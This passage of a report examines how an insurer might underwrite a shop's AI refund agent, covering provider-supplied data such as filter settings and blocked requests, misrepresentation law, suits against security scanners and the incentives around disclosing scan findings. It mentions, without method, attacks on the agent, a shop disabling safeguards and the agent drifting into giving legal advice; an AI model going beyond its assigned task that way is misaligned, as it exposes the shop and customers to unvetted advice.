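Trout and colleagues propose getting data from the companies that provide the agent's model and cloud computing, as a second stage after a period of frequent audits. The table shows how some of the data they list would apply to the refund agent.

| Data from the provider | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Model version | That the shop switched models on 9 February |
| Tool calls, with their order and frequency | That refunds rose from 30 a day to 300 |
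| Approval steps | Whether large refunds still wait for a clerk |
| Filter settings and blocked requests | Whether the shop turned off a safeguard, and how often the provider blocks a request |
| Broad categories of output | That the agent has begun giving legal advice about warranties |

The count of blocked requests could be especially valuable, because the insurer could use it to estimate how often people attack the agent. The provider would miss other things, such as a clerk canceling a refund an hour later, and it would see nothing if the shop ran an open model on its own computers.

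The main objection to sharing an agent's data with an insurer is privacy. The agent's records contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a customer who reports a broken kettle doesn't expect an insurer to read the email. Sharing the data is also a security risk, because the agent's instructions might reveal the exact amount that triggers a clerk's review, and a thief who stole an insurer's files could find that amount for thousands of shops. A shop might also fear that its insurer would use the data to raise the premium or dispute a claim.

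Trout and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access for testers has drawbacks for security and operations, and they suggest using anonymized, aggregate data about outputs. An insurer could answer many of its questions from daily counts of refunds and blocked requests, without seeing any customer's email. If the shop made a claim for a particular refund, the insurer could ask for the full record of that refund.

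### False statements in an application

A misrepresentation is a false statement to the insurer. If it is material, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from the start. Under California law, a false statement is material if it would have affected the insurer's decision to issue the policy, whether or not it harmed the insurer, according to Insurance Business' *U.S. court grants insurer relief for misrepresentation in policy application*. The shop might therefore lose its cover for a leaked address because of a false statement about the refund cap.

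The best-known cyber case is Travelers v. International Control Services. ICS, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, bought a $1 million policy that began in April 2022 and suffered a ransomware attack in May. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers accused ICS of overstating its use of multi-factor authentication. The application allegedly said ICS required it for email, remote access, servers and other systems. Travelers said ICS used it only on the firewall, and the attackers had hit a server.

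Travelers sued in July. By late August the two companies had agreed to rescind the policy from its inception, leaving no cover for any past or future claim. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that each side paid its own legal costs. No judge decided whether the application was false, so the case sets no precedent, but it shows how quickly a customer can lose all its cover, since the agreement came seven weeks after the lawsuit.

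If the shop wrote "an independent company tested our refund agent" but the scan covered only its website, the statement would be false in much the same way as ICS's allegedly was. If the scan did cover the agent and the shop switched models in February, the statement would still have been true when the shop made it, so the insurer would have to rely on a policy term that required notice of such changes. But if the shop repeated the statement on its renewal form the next December without mentioning the new model, the statement could be misleading.

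Under the Insurance Act 2015, a British business must make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it buys a policy. Without waiting to be asked, it must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer to ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to take the risk and on what terms. The business ought to know whatever a reasonable search would reveal, so an owner would probably have to disclose the serious findings of a scan report in the operations manager's inbox, even if the owner had never opened it.

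The presentation must also be reasonably clear and accessible. Sending the insurer a file of thousands of test conversations might not meet that standard if the two wrongful refunds were buried in the middle. The shop should send the full file with a short summary that points to them.

Under the Act, if the business deliberately or recklessly breached the duty, the insurer can cancel the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done if the business had made a fair presentation. An insurer that charged £2,000 but would have charged £5,000 can pay 40% of each claim, so the shop would receive £16,000 for a £40,000 loss. An insurer that would have refused cover can cancel the policy but must return the premium.

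### When the scanning company is wrong

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. This is called subrogation. Insurers have used it against security companies, and the dispute over Heartland Payment Systems is the case most similar to one about a faulty scan.

Thieves stole a huge number of card details from Heartland in 2008. Lexington and Beazley, its insurers, paid Heartland $30 million. In 2018 the insurers sued Trustwave, which had scanned Heartland's systems and certified that the company met the card industry's security rules. Trustwave responded that its assessment did not guarantee against a breach, according to Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach*.

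The attackers had entered through an office application called Payroll Manager, which Trustwave's scans in August and September 2007 did not cover. Heartland's office network should have been separate from its card network, but connections between the two let the attackers cross. The insurers' expert said Trustwave should have found the connections and widened the scans. Trustwave pointed out that the industry's procedures made Heartland responsible for deciding what to scan, and argued that a scan might have missed the flaw anyway.

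In 2019 a Delaware court dismissed most of the insurers' claims because they were filed too late. In March 2024 it refused to decide the rest without a trial. One contract limited Trustwave's liability to the fees it had received, which the insurers estimated at $80,000, or less than 0.3% of the amount they sought. The judge considered such a limit enforceable but found that this one conflicted with Trustwave's promise elsewhere in the contract to cover certain losses. Nearly six years after the lawsuits began, no court had decided whether Trustwave had done the scans carelessly.

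Other cases have also turned on contracts and causes:

- Trustwave had provided scans and attempted break-ins for Euronet, a card processor that later lost about two million card numbers. In 2016 a Delaware court dismissed the insurer's implied-warranty claims but let others continue, according to JD Supra.
- In September 2025 a Chubb company sued Trustwave and another supplier after paying more than $500,000 over a ransomware attack on the staffing company CoWorx, as Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) reported. The complaint says CoWorx would have backed up its files if Trustwave had rated a warning as "high" or "critical", according to Carrier Management (2025).
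- In February 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court revived insurers' claims against the software company Blackbaud over a ransomware attack. A lower court had wanted separate facts for each customer, but the Supreme Court accepted combined claims based on a common contract, according to Insurance Business' *Delaware Supreme Court revives insurer claims in Blackbaud ransomware case*.

These cases suggest that the shop should read its scanning contract before relying on the report. The contract should specify which agent is covered, who decides what to test, and how much the scanning company would pay for a mistake. If that amount is capped at the fees paid, the shop would recover nothing after a free scan. The Blackbaud ruling might matter to a scanning company that wrongly cleared a thousand agents under the same standard contract, because the agents' insurers could try to sue together.

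None of the cases involved an AI agent. It would be harder to prove that a tester of an agent was careless, because even a competent tester can miss an attack that works only occasionally. The insurer would also have to show that the shop would have fixed the weakness if the report had listed it, which would be difficult if the shop had ignored other findings.

It is also unclear whether an insurer could sue for its own reliance on a report it didn't order. Lexington and Beazley were pursuing Heartland's rights, so they faced the limits in Heartland's contracts. An insurer that wants more protection could ask the scanning company to accept responsibility to it in writing, though the company would probably charge for that.

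### The applicant's dilemma

After the scan, the shop has a dated report describing a way to steal money through its refund agent, so it can no longer truthfully say that it knows of none. It may have to disclose the report to an insurer. If a thief later uses the same weakness, the insurer or a customer's lawyer could cite the report to argue that the shop knew about the danger and did nothing.

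Trout and colleagues warn that companies bury the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and say there are signs of this in cyber insurance. They also want claims staff to use test results and records of near misses to check whether customers did what they promised. That would help insurers reject dishonest claims, but it would also give nervous companies another reason not to test.

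Some cyber insurers refuse claims when customers leave known software flaws unpatched for too long. In *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (DiSabatino, 2025), Tiago Henriques of Coalition objects that making customers responsible for every flaw could damage trust in cyber insurance. If an insurer applied a similar rule to agents, it might count the time allowed for a fix from the date on the scan report, which a business that had never run a scan would not have.

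A dishonest shop owner might hide a bad scan result if a claim seems unlikely enough. Suppose disclosing the result would add $600 to the premium, and hiding it would let the insurer refuse a $40,000 claim. If the owner expects a 5% chance of such a claim, hiding the result costs $2,000 on average, so disclosure is cheaper. At a 1% chance, hiding it costs $400 on average, which is less than the added premium.

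Avoiding the scan would leave the weakness in place, and the policy might not cover a theft of the shop's own money. The shop would do better to scan the agent before applying, fix what it can, and send the insurer both the original finding and the retest result.

Insurers could make it easier for customers to disclose weaknesses that take a long time to fix. Trout and colleagues propose two rounds of audits, with time for repairs in between. Customers who made the repairs would keep their terms, while the others could face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal. An insurer could apply the same idea to scans by promising not to use a newly disclosed weakness against the shop for 30 days, as long as the shop capped refunds at $20 during the repair.
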